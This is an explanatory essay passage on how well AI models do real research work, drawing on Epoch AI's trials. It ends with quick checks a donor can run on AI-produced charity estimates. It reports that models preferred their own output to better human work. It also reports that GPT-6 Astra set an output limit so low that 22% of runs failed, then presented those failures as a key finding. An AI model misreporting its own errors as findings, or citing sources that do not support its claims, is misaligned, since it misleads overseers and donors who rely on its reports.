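The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's jobs and had people grade the work. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, one attempt per task and no human help. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index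 of benchmark results. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

This kind of preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answer may deserve the high rating the model gives it. Epoch's comparison avoids that problem only if its graders correctly judged which work was better, and they may have favoured their own organisation's style.

Models' preference for their own work also seems to depend on the task. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) had four models write drafts that broke an instruction, then offered each model an edit that an automatic checker had confirmed would fix the fault. They found little or no sign that models resisted valid corrections because the draft was their own. Only part of a charity estimate can be checked automatically. Software can check the multiplication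 and whether a link works, but it can't settle whether the analyst should have counted the benefits to adults.

A sensible approach is to have software check what it can and experts in the field judge the rest, without telling them which answers came from a model. A model from another company can do a first review, but it may make the same mistakes it is supposed to catch.

Graders should also report errors large enough to change the recommendation separately from the score, because an average score can hide them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that work meeting 65% of their criteria still counts as a failed task, because a person has to find and fix the rest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone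 who read only the write-up might have believed it. In a charity estimate, if nine of ten inputs are right but the death rate is ten times too high, the estimate meets 90% of the criteria and makes the programme look ten times as good as it is.

### What a donor can check in ten minutes

An individual donor can't run 100 questions or hire graders, but a few quick checks will catch some of the worst faults:

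1. **Redo the sum (two minutes).** Multiply and divide the model's figures with a calculator. If $5 per child, 5 deaths per 1,000 and a 20% reduction don't give $5,000, there is a mistake in the arithmetic or the units, or a step that the answer doesn't show.
2. **Open one source (four minutes).** Ask which input would change the choice most, open the page cited for it and search for the number. Check that it refers to the same place, outcome and period.
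3. **Ask again (two minutes).** Start a new conversation, list the programmes in the opposite order and leave out any opinion or hoped-for figure. If the recommendation changes, the original one deserves little weight.
4. **Find the break-even weight (two minutes).** Divide the person-years of doubled income by the deaths averted, and decide whether averting a death matters more or less than that.

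A donor with time for only one check should usually open the cited source. Even the best research agent that Onweller and colleagues tested cited pages that did not support almost a quarter of its claims. Checking the arithmetic or asking the question again would not reveal this problem.
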